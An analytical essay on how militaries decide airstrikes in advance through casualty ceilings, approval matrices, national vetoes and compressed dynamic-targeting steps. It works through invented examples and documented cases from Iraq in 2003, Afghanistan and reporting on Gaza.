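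In ordinary speech a risk is acceptable if a reasonable person would run it. In a targeting order it is a level that a commander has stated. U.S. Joint Forces Command lists what the commander should weigh in setting it:

- danger to friendly forces, including from their own side's fire
- danger to civilians
- the disruption caused by taking aircraft from planned missions
- the chance that two units will attack the same target
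- the use of a weapon that is not the best one for the job

Commanders must weigh all this against the danger of letting the target go. According to the handbook, commanders are expected to accept more risk to civilians and their own troops for a quick strike on weapons of mass destruction in a major war, and to coordinate more carefully in a small operation.

Its most permissive example concerns "time-critical" targets, a small group of time-sensitive targets that some American commands treated as needing immediate attack. General Tommy Franks, who then led U.S. Central Command, said in 2001 that a time-sensitive target still left time to coordinate and clear the airspace. With a time-critical one, such as a Scud missile in the Gulf War, he said the force was already attacking and just warned aircraft to get out of the way.

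The sample order for these targets is written for a hypothetical enemy with nuclear weapons. The first component to find a missile known or suspected to carry such a weapon must attack it immediately, informing the other components without waiting for their agreement. The commander accepts in advance the risk of killing friendly troops, losing equipment and duplicating effort.

The word "suspected" lowers the standard of evidence as well as removing a delay. The sample order accepts the risk of hitting friendly troops but does not mention civilian deaths, although the handbook's general explanation of such orders includes collateral damage. An officer who received this order would have to look elsewhere to learn how many civilians he could endanger.

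The handbook also has a sample procedure for firing through airspace that friendly aircraft are using. An officer who cannot clear the airspace in time defers a lower-priority target. For a high-priority target, he notifies the air component and lets the ground unit fire once controllers confirm that a warning has been broadcast. A staff that moves a target type up the list may therefore expose friendly pilots to more danger.

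### Decisions kept at the top

Some targets need approval from above the operations centre. U.S. Joint Forces Command notes that political considerations may require approval from the combatant commander, who is responsible for a whole region or function, or from the Secretary of Defense. American doctrine calls these targets sensitive. A target can be sensitive because the expected civilian harm exceeds a national threshold, or because a strike could have serious political consequences even if it hurt nobody nearby. A dam or a head of state would be obvious examples.

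When a decision is kept at the top, someone with wider knowledge and political responsibility makes it, but a fleeting target may escape. An official who prefers no strike to a mistaken one may accept that risk. An approval matrix can therefore restrain a force without forbidding anything, by requiring approval from someone who takes a long time to reach.

### The national veto in coalitions

Coalition operations add another set of approvals. Governments lend aircraft to a multinational commander but usually keep the right to refuse particular missions, a right officers call the "red card". The red card holder commonly sits in the air operations centre with a legal adviser and checks each proposed strike against their own country's law, policy and rules of engagement.

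A country's red card normally blocks only the use of its own forces. If a Danish officer refused a mission for Danish jets, the operations centre could offer it to another country whose rules allowed the strike. The veto keeps a government out of a strike it considers wrong, but it protects the people near the target only if no one else is willing and able to attack.

Governments can sometimes obtain more than this through political pressure. After NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, the French president, Jacques Chirac, said publicly that bridges in Belgrade were still standing because France had objected. France had influenced what the whole alliance attacked, well before any crew was in the air.

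In a fast strike, the national red card holder is under the same time pressure as any other approver, often with less information. He may have a few minutes to judge a strike whose strongest evidence he is not cleared to see. U.S. European Command warned in its 2001 procedures that limits on sharing American-only intelligence could slow coalition attacks on time-sensitive targets. A government can reduce the pressure on its red card holder by telling him beforehand which target types and levels of expected harm it will always refuse.

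### Ceilings on expected civilian deaths

A casualty ceiling is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority or may not proceed. Analysts estimate the deaths by combining the area the weapon will endanger with the number of people they think will be in it at that time. An officer with a ceiling of five may approve a strike with an estimate of four but must refer one with an estimate of six.

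A casualty ceiling limits only the expected harm, while the legal test of proportionality weighs that harm against the expected military advantage and so sets no fixed number. Under the Pentagon dictionary definition that U.S. Joint Forces Command reprinted, incidental harm is lawful as long as it is not excessive in light of the overall military advantage expected from the attack.

A strike can therefore be below the casualty ceiling and still be unlawful. If an officer may approve strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, four expected deaths would still be hard to justify for one empty supply lorry. Twelve expected deaths could be lawful if the target is a nuclear missile about to be fired at a city, but the same officer would have to refer that decision to a superior. The ceiling only determines who weighs the expected deaths against the military value of the target. Staffs can roughly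 account for that value by setting higher ceilings for more valuable types of target, but they are then judging an average target of that type rather than the one a crew will find.

The wording of the ceiling also matters, because "expected" deaths may mean an average. If a strike on a launcher would certainly kill four people in the house beside it, the estimate is four. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that forty people are sheltering in the cellar and would all die, the estimate is also four. An officer with a ceiling of five could approve both strikes, although the second could kill eight times as many people as his ceiling appears to allow.

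Most ceilings also apply to one strike at a time. An operations centre could approve a hundred strikes in a week, each expected to kill five people, without anyone having to ask a more senior officer about the 500 expected deaths. A commander who cares about the total needs a separate limit, or at least a running count.

### The American cutoff value

The US military called such a ceiling the non-combatant cutoff value. Its best-known figure comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Michael Gordon (2003) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Air Raids in '02 Prepared for War in Iraq* that air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. Marc Garlasco, who had helped select high-value targets at the Pentagon, later gave the same number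 in interviews.

This is good evidence that 30 was the threshold for referring a strike to Rumsfeld, not a ban on strikes above it. Referral may still have limited harm, if commanders held back or redesigned strikes they did not want to defend to him. But when the higher authority approves every request, the procedure limits harm only when subordinates decide not to ask.

Later figures were usually lower and varied with the target. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, recalled that the value was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander but would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Tom Vanden Brook (2016) reported in the USA Today article *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIL* that the Pentagon had begun to permit strikes in certain areas that might kill up to ten civilians. In the battle for Mosul, commanders also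 gave officers closer to the fighting more power to approve strikes.

It is unclear from public documents whether the United States still uses a cutoff value, and its public doctrine contains no current figure. Even if the term has disappeared, a commander could do much the same thing by stating in an operation's orders who may approve each level of expected harm.

### Ceilings reported in Gaza

Israel has not published the casualty ceilings it used after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. The public knows about them mainly through journalists who spoke to serving and former personnel, most of them anonymous.

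*"Lavender"* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham reported that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. His sources said the army had on several occasions authorized more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. They also described checks on individual targets that lasted only seconds.

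Patrick Kingsley and colleagues (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that an order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. They drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars, they reported, officers could approve most strikes only if they expected no civilian harm, with exceptions for up to five civilians and rarely for ten or more. The order thus raised the ceiling and lowered the rank needed to approve a strike, and each change increases the effect of the other.

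The newspaper also reported that on 8 October the high command allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and that it removed this limit two days later. Officials called the limit a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, told the paper that officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The army tightened some of its rules from November, according to the report, but they remained looser than before the war.

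The Israeli army rejected central parts of this account. Replying to *"Lavender"*, it denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not strike when that harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods in a conflict unlike any other.

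The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can have a ceiling of 20 and still require officers to weigh each strike below it. They conflict over whether officers weighed each strike or treated the number as an allowance. The ceilings alone don't show which they did. Records of strikes that officers refused even though the estimate was under the ceiling would be much better evidence, but the army has not published any.

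### An invented matrix

A small example shows how these advance decisions combine. The matrix below is invented and represents no real force's rules.

| Target type | Priority | Evidence required | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 1 | Two independent sources | Operations-centre director up to 5 expected civilian deaths; joint force commander above 5 |
| Air-defence radar | 2 | One electronic and one visual source | Aircrew at 0; air component commander above 0 |
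| Senior officer in a vehicle | 1 | Two sources, including one visual | Joint force commander always |

A crew detects a radar's signal and then sees the antenna in an empty field. If it expects no civilian deaths, it may attack without calling anyone. If a farmhouse is beside the antenna and the estimate is one civilian death, the crew must ask the air component commander. The operations-centre director cannot approve this strike, although he may accept five expected civilian deaths for a launcher. Whoever wrote the table judged that destroying a launcher justifies more danger to civilians than destroying a radar.

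The radar row lets the crew approve a strike only if the casualty estimate is zero. This limit is weak if the crew also makes the estimate, because its own judgment then determines whether it has the authority to strike. A commander could fix this by requiring the operations centre to supply the estimate, but that would require the radio call that the row was designed to avoid.

The senior officer's row contains no number because the joint force commander decides every time. He may want to weigh the political effects of the death, or he may distrust identifications of people in moving cars. The row also needs a named deputy, or nobody can approve a strike while the commander is asleep. The table gives launchers and senior officers the same priority, 1, so if one of each appears at the same time, someone has to choose between them on the spot.

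Now suppose the commander changes the launcher's ceiling from 5 to 10. Over the next month the force finds 40 launchers with the required evidence. For 32 of them the estimate is 5 or less, for six it is between 6 and 10, and for two it is above 10. The change affects only the six in the middle, whose estimates average eight deaths.

Under the old ceiling, staffs refer all six launchers to the joint force commander. Three drive away while the staffs wait for an answer, and he refuses a strike on one of the other three. The force carries out two strikes, with 16 expected civilian deaths. Under the new ceiling, suppose the director approves all six strikes in time. The force then destroys four more launchers, and expected civilian deaths rise to 48. The commander made that choice when he raised the ceiling, before anyone had found the six launchers, and he may never hear about them individually.

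Changing the evidence cell has a different effect. Suppose that in the same month the force also receives 20 single-source reports of launchers, of which 12 are correct and eight concern civilian lorries or buses. If the commander reduces the requirement from two sources to one, the force can attack all 20. The ceiling offers little protection against the eight mistakes. Analysts count the civilians near a target on the assumption that they have identified it correctly, so if they mistake a bus for a launcher, the estimate leaves out its passengers. The estimate could then be zero, and the director would have the authority to approve an attack on a full bus.

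## What is left to decide in the minutes before a strike

A staff that finds a missile launcher faces three kinds of decision before anyone can strike it: inherited, applied and new. The advance guidance has already settled the inherited decisions, and nobody reopens them. Under the invented matrix, for instance, nobody has to discuss whether launchers are worth attacking. For applied decisions, somebody has to judge whether this launcher meets a condition in the guidance, such as confirmation by two independent sources. New decisions arise when the guidance doesn't cover the case or seems wrong for it.

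When guidance is vague, a staff can believe it is applying a commander's decision when it is making one itself. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. She describes the political guidance that reaches NATO commanders as often very broad and vague, and warns that lower-level objectives may be vague too.

### A launcher on a twelve-minute clock

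The following case is invented. It uses the launcher row of the matrix, with the operations-centre director's original ceiling of five expected civilian deaths.

At minute 0, a radar aircraft detects a vehicle that has stopped beside a farmhouse. At minute 4, a drone's camera shows that the vehicle is a launcher. Analysts estimate that a strike would kill three civilians, and the director approves the strike at minute 8. A fighter's bomb hits the launcher at minute 9. The launcher would otherwise have driven away at minute 12.

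The find step begins with a detection and ends with a decision about what to do with it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the staff may pursue the object at once, pass it to the planners for a later day, keep looking or discard it. They may also recognize it as a target already planned for a strike. The radar crew was watching this road because planners had judged that launchers were likely to use it. This follows U.S. Air Force guidance, which tells commanders to anticipate what their sensors will find and not to ask for "unfocused detection". With the search area and the launcher's high priority already decided, the staff only have to judge whether the radar return deserves a closer look.

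In the fix step, the staff establish what the object is, exactly where it is and how long it will probably stay. For a planned target, analysts may have done much of this long before. In a reservation to the doctrine that NATO (2016) adopted, Italy held that dynamic targeting is the only kind in which positive identification must always happen during execution, and that it belongs in the fix step. The staff also estimate the "window of vulnerability", the time during which they can still hit the target. If launcher crews usually stay for about 12 minutes, analysts may assume that this crew will too, but they cannot know.

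Tracking lasts until the staff know what effect the strike had. If a cloud hides the launcher from the drone for a minute, someone has to decide whether the vehicle that reappears is the same one. If the staff lose track of the target, the Joint Chiefs expect them to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. The staff can also face a choice that the matrix does not cover, which is whether to strike the launcher now or follow it because it might lead the drone to a depot with ten more. Analysts can sometimes avoid that choice by tracing a target backwards through recorded data to its base, which the Air Force says proved especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

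The target step involves the most checks and can take the longest. The staff first validate the target by checking the launcher against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law. They look at the no-strike and restricted target lists, estimate civilian harm, clear the area of friendly forces and match an aircraft to the job. Nearly all of this means applying conditions that others have set. The remaining decisions are mostly about method, such as which bomb to use and which direction to attack from.

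The director then approves or refuses the strike. If he assumes that an estimate below his ceiling is reason enough to approve, he treats a decision he still has to make, by applying the guidance to this strike, as one already settled in advance.

In the engage step, a controller sends the order, the pilot must receive and understand it, and someone confirms that the target is hostile. The Joint Chiefs want identification to continue throughout the engagement in case anything changes. In the assess step, the drone crew looks for damage. This first look is generally not enough to recommend another attack, but a commander may authorize one after a confirmed miss, depending on the target's priority and the weapons available.

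| Step and time | Inherited | Applied | New, if it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, minute 0 | Launchers have top priority; sensors watch this road | Does the radar return look like a launcher? | The vehicle fits no row of the matrix |
| Fix, minutes 0–4 | Two independent sources must agree | Do they agree, and is the location accurate enough? | The sources contradict each other |
| Track, from minute 4 | Launchers have first call on the drone | Is this still the same vehicle? | Should the force follow it to its depot instead? |
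| Target, minutes 1–8 | The no-strike list, the ceiling and the approving officer | Is the strike lawful, permitted and worth three expected deaths? | Which bomb, fuse setting and direction of attack? |
| Engage, minutes 8–9 | The form of the order and who sends it | Is the target still hostile, and do the conditions still hold? | Something has changed since the approval |
| Assess, from minute 9 | The damage that counts as success | Did the bomb cause it? | People have gathered around the wreck |

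In this easy version, the only new decisions are about how to attack. Planned targets go through the same steps on the day, but the Joint Chiefs note that in that case the steps just confirm earlier decisions, or sometimes lead to a change or cancellation.

### Three changes to the case

Suppose a bus parks beside the launcher at minute 7, before the director has decided. The analysts raise their estimate from three deaths to eight. Under the matrix, eight is above the director's ceiling, so he has to refer the strike to the joint force commander. Since the order and the bomb's fall take another minute, the commander has until about minute 11 to answer. He can approve the strike, refuse it or ask whether a smaller bomb would reduce the number. He might also wait for the bus to leave and risk losing the launcher.

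The referral happens only if someone sees the bus and someone else changes the estimate. If the bus arrives halfway through minute 8, the director has already approved the strike based on an estimate of three, and the pilot or drone crew has seconds to notice and object. Once the bomb is falling, the crew can often steer a laser-guided weapon away from the target, but it generally cannot redirect one that follows satellite coordinates.

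A smaller change may have no effect under the matrix. If a few farmworkers stop beside the launcher and the estimate rises from three to five, the strike is still within the director's authority. He might have refused it at five, but the matrix doesn't require anyone to ask him again.

In another version, the drone crew sees the launcher's crew climb out at minute 6 and hurry away, apparently abandoning it. Nothing in the launcher's row changes, since the vehicle is still a launcher confirmed by two sources, with an estimate of three. It also remains a lawful target. But a launcher without a crew will not drive away at minute 12, so there may no longer be a reason to strike quickly. The force could wait until the family has left the farmhouse, or send troops to capture the launcher.

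The same behaviour could also mean that a launch is perhaps a minute away, because some missile crews leave the launcher before firing it by remote control. Waiting would then be the worst choice. Or the men may be trying to surrender, which would protect them from attack, although running away would not by itself. Someone has to interpret what they are doing and tell the director that his deadline may be wrong. A commander could add a row for abandoned launchers, but it would help only after someone had decided that this launcher was abandoned.

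In the last version, the confirmation at minute 4 comes from an analyst at another headquarters. He has read the radar aircraft's report on a shared network and repeats it in his own report without adding any evidence. The staff see two reports from two places and record a second source. The matrix requires independent sources, so the strike does not meet its condition, but nobody can tell that from the row or from a worksheet that records only whether a second source agrees.

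Suppose that of every 100 vehicles the staff assess, 20 are launchers and 80 are lorries, and that each source identifies 90 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 10 per cent of the lorries for launchers. One source would then report 26 launchers, of which 18 would be real, so its reports would be right 69 per cent of the time. If a second source makes its mistakes independently, both would report about 16 of the launchers and about one of the lorries, and their joint reports would be right 95 per cent of the time. If the second source merely repeats the first, the figure stays at 69 per cent. Staff who wrongly believed the sources were independent would expect about one strike in 20 to hit a lorry, when nearly one in three would.

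Sources can also influence each other less obviously. A drone operator who knows he is looking for a launcher may see one in a blurred shape. Commanders can deal with part of the problem in advance by listing which pairs of sources count as independent. But when the target appears, someone still has to find out where a report came from, and the staff have four minutes to do that and make a decision.

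### How staffs save time

The main method is to run the steps in parallel. In the launcher case, suppose that the work takes this long:

- confirming the launcher: four minutes
- checking the lists and other restrictions: two
- estimating civilian deaths: three
- clearing the airspace: two
- the director's decision: one
- the fighter's flight to the launcher: six
- sending the order and dropping the bomb: one

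If each task begins only when the one before it has finished, the bomb lands at minute 19, seven minutes after the launcher has left. The staff can instead send the fighter at minute 1, check the restrictions while the drone is still looking, and clear the airspace while analysts estimate the deaths. Only the confirmation, the estimate, the decision and the order then have to follow one another, and together they take nine minutes. Software, including AI tools, can shorten some of these tasks.

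Working in parallel means acting on information that may turn out to be wrong. The fighter leaves its planned mission because of one radar return, so if the vehicle is a lorry, the force has interrupted that mission for nothing. The staff also check the restrictions against a rough position. If the drone then shows the launcher 300 metres further on, next to a clinic, they have to check again. Staff in a hurry may forget because the check is already marked complete on the worksheet.

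Positioning aircraft and sensors beforehand shortens the flight to the target. A fighter that leaves at minute 1 from six minutes away arrives at minute 7, in time for the approval, but one that starts twelve minutes away arrives at minute 13, after the launcher has left. The drone can confirm the launcher by minute 4 only if planners have kept the drone nearby.

An armed drone can save still more time because it can find, identify and attack the target. The U.S. Air Force says this may nearly merge the find and fix steps, and may let the crew complete the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval process. The Joint Chiefs add that a single aircraft may also be able to assess the result. But fewer people outside the crew then review the evidence. Under the invented matrix, an armed drone could not strike the launcher on its own evidence, since it would be only one source.

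Rehearsed procedures save time because staff already know whom to call. The Air Force wants staffs to practise sharing sensor data, choosing an aircraft, obtaining approval and keeping weapons clear of friendly forces. It prefers one team for all dynamic targets, because separate teams may become isolated and stop sharing information. Liaison officers from the other services and allied forces sit with the air staff, so a short conversation may be enough to establish where friendly troops are.

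Settling questions in advance saves time before a strike, but the team still needs time to check whether the answers fit the situation. A rehearsed team can reach the director in ten seconds and still have to wait for the drone's camera.

### What staffs must still check, and what they give up

Staffs may do the checks faster, but they may not normally skip any. The U.S. Air Force requires the operations staff to complete every validation and approval step required for a planned target. They must check the strike against the law, the rules of engagement and the lists, and review the expected civilian harm. Someone must also confirm that the target is hostile before the attack. The Joint Chiefs allow a commander to accept more risk with targets of opportunity, but measures to prevent friendly fire must remain in place.

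Older texts describe narrow exceptions, such as the sample order for nuclear missiles. In a 1997 manual, the U.S. Air Force and the other services allowed forces to bypass normal coordination only in rare cases that the joint force commander had identified. In 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command worded its exception more broadly, saying that staffs still perform each phase of the targeting cycle except in "unique" cases specified by the commander. That exception could cover more than coordination.

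The published steps have no minimum times, so a lawyer who looks at the launcher file for ten seconds has carried out the legal check, as has one who studies it for ten minutes. How thorough a compressed check is depends on what the staff prepared beforehand and on whether the target has unusual features. Ten seconds may be enough for a launcher in an empty field, but probably not to notice that two reports have the same origin.

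The U.S. Air Force acknowledges two significant limitations of dynamic targeting, one of which is that staffs analyse the choice of weapon in less detail. They may give less thought to the fuse setting, which determines whether a bomb explodes in the air, on contact or after penetrating the target. They may also neglect the direction of attack. A bomb that approaches the launcher over the farmhouse, for example, may land on the family if it falls short. The aircraft close enough to strike may also carry the wrong munition. The Air Force says all this can increase the risk that the mission will fail or that the strike will harm civilians or friendly troops.

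The other limitation is greater danger to the aircrew. Planners normally support aircraft entering defended airspace with others that jam the enemy's radars and suppress its air defences. A crew diverted at short notice may have to go without that support, and with less analysis of the threats on its route. The Air Force also warns that deciding this quickly leaves too little time for detailed coordination, which adds to the risk.

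These drawbacks are greatest where the method of attack matters most. A large bomb will probably destroy a launcher in the desert whatever its fuse setting. If the launcher is beside a farmhouse, a different fuse or a smaller bomb might reduce the estimate from three deaths to one, but the staff need time to work that out. If they skip the comparison, the director sees only the estimate for the available weapon and may accept three deaths without learning that there was a better option.

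Staffs may also have less time to consider whether the target is more useful intact. The Joint Chiefs want commanders to consider what intelligence they would lose by carrying out a planned strike. If analysts have been listening to the launcher's radio for weeks, someone has to say so before minute 8.

### Published times from Iraq

Detailed times for real strikes are scarce and are often measured from different starting points. One of the better-documented cases is the attack of 7 April 2003 on a building in the Mansour district of Baghdad, where American intelligence believed Saddam Hussein was meeting his sons and senior officials. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 405th Air Expeditionary Wing*, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Swan, the B-1 bomber's weapons officer, said it took 12 minutes from receiving the coordinates to put the bombs on the target.

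Others made the decision to strike before the crew's 12 minutes began, and they took longer over it. Dawn's *Saddam had 45 minutes to escape says crew* puts the time from the intelligence report to the bombing at 45 minutes, which leaves about 33 minutes before the bomber received the coordinates. This fits a SpaceDaily report that the coordinates took less than an hour to go from an observer on the ground through the chain of command to the control aircraft.

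The crew still had to locate the target, check the enemy's air defences, choose weapons, enter the coordinates and plan an escape route, Swan says in the U.S. Air Force's *B-1 crew describes taking out 'The Big One'*. In VOA's *US Air Force Reacted Quickly to Intelligence Info on Saddam Location* (2003), he says the crew checked the coordinates three times with the airborne controller. The crew knew it was attacking a priority leadership target but was not told who was inside. The pilot, Captain Chris Wachter, told the U.S. Air Force that "the key is not what the target is" but using the right weapon and the right coordinates.

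Others had already decided that the building was worth attacking, and the crew checked that it would hit the right coordinates with the right weapon. Three checks could catch a mistyped digit, but not a mistake about who was in the building. Saddam Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *B-1 crew members receive Distinguished Flying Crosses*, the same crew's other targets on that flight included nine parts of an air-defence missile system in Tikrit, among them missiles, radars and support vehicles. The crew hit all nine in a single pass within 15 minutes of receiving the coordinates. Again, the 15 minutes exclude the time others had already spent finding and selecting the targets.

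An earlier attempt to kill Saddam Hussein was much slower. On 20 March 2003, two F-117 stealth aircraft bombed a bunker where American officials believed he was sleeping. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Baghdad Strikes* says that the pilots released their bombs five hours after first hearing of the mission. Human Rights Watch describes the strike as an attack on a target of opportunity, based on late intelligence that proved incorrect. Five hours is far too short for the normal tasking cycle, so this was also dynamic targeting, but it left much more time for questions than the launcher case does.

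For that war as a whole, StrategyPage (2003) reported that time-sensitive strikes often took as little as twenty minutes but usually took closer to an hour. It published no records to support these figures, so they are only a rough guide. Most of the more precise times come from crews and officials describing strikes they had completed. These accounts leave out targets that drove away while staff were still checking them, and strikes that somebody stopped in time.

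## How strikes run on advance guidance have turned out

Armed forces publish how fast they struck more readily than what they hit. To judge advance decisions by their results, an investigator would need to know what the guidance required, what the staff believed about each target, what the weapon hit and who died. Commanders usually keep the guidance and the intelligence secret, and outsiders have to reconstruct the damage from craters, hospital records and interviews. Enough is public about strikes in Iraq, Afghanistan, Mosul and the Iranian town of Minab to draw some conclusions about the guidance as well as the damage. These cases are not a representative sample, because investigators mostly examine strikes in which civilians died.

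### Iraq, 2003: fifty strikes on leaders

On 30 April 2003 the air headquarters issued an official count for the invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The air commander and U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, had defined three types of time-sensitive target: leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. In 30 days the force carried out 156 missions against them, 50 against leaders, 102 against weapons of mass destruction and four against terrorists. It carried out another 686 against what the Air Force called dynamic targets, meaning highly mobile or otherwise important targets to which controllers diverted aircraft already in the air.

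Air Force Magazine (2003) put the number of individual strikes in the air war at about 20,000, so these 842 missions were roughly 4 per cent of the total if each mission counts as one strike. But about 78 per cent of the air effort went to supporting ground forces, often by sending aircraft to an area to attack the enemy forces they found there. Probably nobody had planned most of those attacks target by target either. The 842 include only the missions that the air headquarters recorded under its two special headings, and the number of unplanned strikes in the ordinary sense must have been much larger.

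The Air Force counted missions but did not report whether they succeeded. It called the document an initial listing of facts, not an analysis. A priority list can assume targets that do not exist. The Air Force counted 102 missions against weapons of mass destruction, but American inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq, although the category may have included missiles that could have carried them.

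Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target* concluded that none of the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed its intended target. According to the organization's *Accounts From 'Off Target'* (2003), its researchers spent five weeks in Iraq in April and May 2003, visited dozens of battlefields and bomb sites, and gathered more than 200 interviews with survivors, doctors, soldiers and others. They examined four of the strikes and counted 42 dead civilians: one at the Dora farm where the war began, 17 in Basra, 18 in the Mansour district of Baghdad and six in its Karrada district. The American military later acknowledged that the Dora farm had no bunker.

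Those four strikes were not chosen at random, so their average death toll cannot be multiplied by 50 to estimate the total. VOA reported a toll of nearly 100 for all the leadership strikes. That figure may include 49 people killed in two other towns, in attacks that the researchers suspected were aimed at leaders but could not confirm.

The failure to kill any of the intended targets is stronger evidence, because it covers all 50 strikes. If each strike had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, all 50 would fail in only about one in 200 such campaigns, or about one in 13 if the chance were one in twenty. The strikes were not fully independent, since several relied on the same kind of intelligence, but the true success rate was almost certainly low.

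### Which part of the Iraq guidance failed

Much of the decision to strike Iraqi leaders was made before the war. Central Command had a list of 55 wanted Iraqis and counted leaders among its time-sensitive targets. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then on the Joint Staff, told reporters that fleeting targets got an accelerated legal review but "all fit into pre-thought out criteria". Nothing public suggests that anyone attacked a leader without authority. Military commanders are lawful targets, and killing Saddam Hussein might have shortened the war.

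The weak point was the evidence about where the leaders were. According to Human Rights Watch, American intelligence located them largely by intercepting Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a GPS chip. The manufacturer gave the chip's accuracy as a radius of 100 metres, so a caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. The bombs dropped on Mansour had a published accuracy of 13 metres. The crew that checked its coordinates three times could therefore hit a chosen point far more precisely than anyone could locate the man being targeted.

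A fix accurate to 100 metres would meet the 150-metre standard that the Joint Targeting School suggests for shelling an enemy battery. That standard is reasonable for guns in open country, where a shell that misses will probably land in a field, but in Mansour a bomb that missed the right house would hit someone else's house.

The phone also had to belong to the right person and be in his hand. Iraqi leaders may have known about the tracking and used phones as decoys. Central Command stopped its troops from using Thuraya phones in early April because it feared the enemy could exploit them. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq* records the Pentagon's statement that other sources supported the phone signals. Informants reportedly confirmed the strikes at Dora, Basra and Mansour, but all three missed the men they were aimed at.

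The public evidence doesn't show whether the guidance set no standard for how precisely the staff had to locate a leader in a city, or set one that a phone signal and an informant could meet. Staffs also didn't always carry out the check on civilian harm properly. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was too little time. The problem in Basra may have been different. The researchers inferred that the estimate there had allowed for heavy civilian harm and that officers had accepted it because of the value of the target, Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali".

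A bad standard can stay in use if nobody reports its results. In Iraq the force made 50 attempts on leaders without stopping the practice. A senior Central Command official described damage assessment in the war as "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. In Kosovo in 1999, by contrast, NATO changed its rules of engagement after learning that its pilots had mistaken civilian convoys for military ones.

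Some kinds of fast strike did not have this problem. Human Rights Watch found one reported case of aircraft mistakenly hitting a civilian vehicle, and no civilian deaths from air attacks on Iraqi forces in the field except where cluster bombs were involved. A tank in the desert is easier to identify than a man inside a house. According to VOA, a Pentagon official who had not yet read *Off Target* replied that attacks on leaders could shorten wars and that civilian casualties had been lower than expected. Both claims may be true, but they don't change how accurate the phone fixes were.

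### Afghanistan, 2006 to 2008: planned and rapid strikes

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) comes closer to a direct comparison between planned and unplanned strikes. The organization built a database of airstrikes reported from November 2005 to July 2008 in the American air command's daily summaries. To estimate deaths, it compared information from the United Nations, the Afghan human rights commission, a security office for aid groups, hospitals and the press. It used minimum figures for bombs dropped and called its casualty estimates conservative. Officers who planned airstrikes told the researchers the numbers were the best they had seen outside classified channels.

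| Period | Airstrikes that killed civilians | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 |
| January–July 2008 | 12 | 119 |

At most two of these 47 strikes seem to have been planned. One killed four people in December 2006, but researchers were not sure it was planned. The other killed seven at a religious school in June 2007, but military sources suggested it might have been a rocket attack rather than an airstrike. Even if both were planned airstrikes, rapid strikes account for 45 of the 47 attacks and about 98 per cent of the 556 deaths. The total omits the disputed strike at Azizabad in August 2008, which came after the period ended.

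The contrast is large, but it compares counts of harmful strikes, not rates. Human Rights Watch did not publish the total number of planned or rapid strikes. Rapid strikes would have had to be 22 or 23 times as common as planned ones for both kinds to be equally likely to kill civilians. That ratio is so high that a real difference in risk is plausible, but the difference can't be calculated from these figures.

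The two groups of strikes also had different purposes. Many rapid strikes supported "troops in contact", meaning ground troops who had unexpectedly met the enemy. A small special forces team in an ambush can't choose the village or wait for a better moment. The insurgents have often chosen the place, sometimes because civilians live there. Planners can pick an isolated house and reject a target if striking it looks too dangerous for the neighbours. Because of this, some of the difference in results would remain even if both kinds of strike had been checked equally carefully.

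Some of these attacks were not dynamic targeting in the doctrinal sense. A unit that calls for bombs to save itself may be acting under its right of self-defence or the procedures for close air support, and the operations centre may never apply its approval matrix. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of time and observation than about any particular targeting procedure.

Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, a chapter of the same report, describes more checks before planned strikes than before strikes in support of troops under fire. Before a planned strike, observers watched for civilians for hours or days, analysts formally estimated the risk, and the pilot had to identify the target visually. When troops were under fire, one of the few checks was a quick assessment by the controller on the ground, who might also be under fire. A senior American military lawyer said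 that his side never bombed a compound when it knew civilians were inside, and that problems arose "when we don't know".

A strike in Kapisa province on 4 March 2007 is a useful case because no ground troops were in contact with the enemy. After a rocket missed an American outpost, pilots saw two men with rifles enter a compound. After an hour of mortar fire, an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house and killed nine civilians, including five women and three children. A military spokesman said the force had not known that civilians were there. But Human Rights Watch reports that, according to a relative, American troops had searched the house the day before and seen women and children. If so, somebody in the force knew that women and children had been in the house, and the people ordering the strike either did not have that information or did not use it.

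American and NATO troops followed the same rules when they attacked on their own initiative, but they defined hostile intent differently when they defended themselves. NATO defined it as "manifest and overwhelming force", while the Americans required only the threat of imminent force. One American general added that imminent need not mean instantaneous. An American unit could therefore call in bombs when an allied unit in the same valley could not. A senior American commander defended the broader definition because it gave the officer on the spot flexibility. Human Rights Watch thought it was likely to lead to mistaken attacks because many civilians in the country carried weapons.

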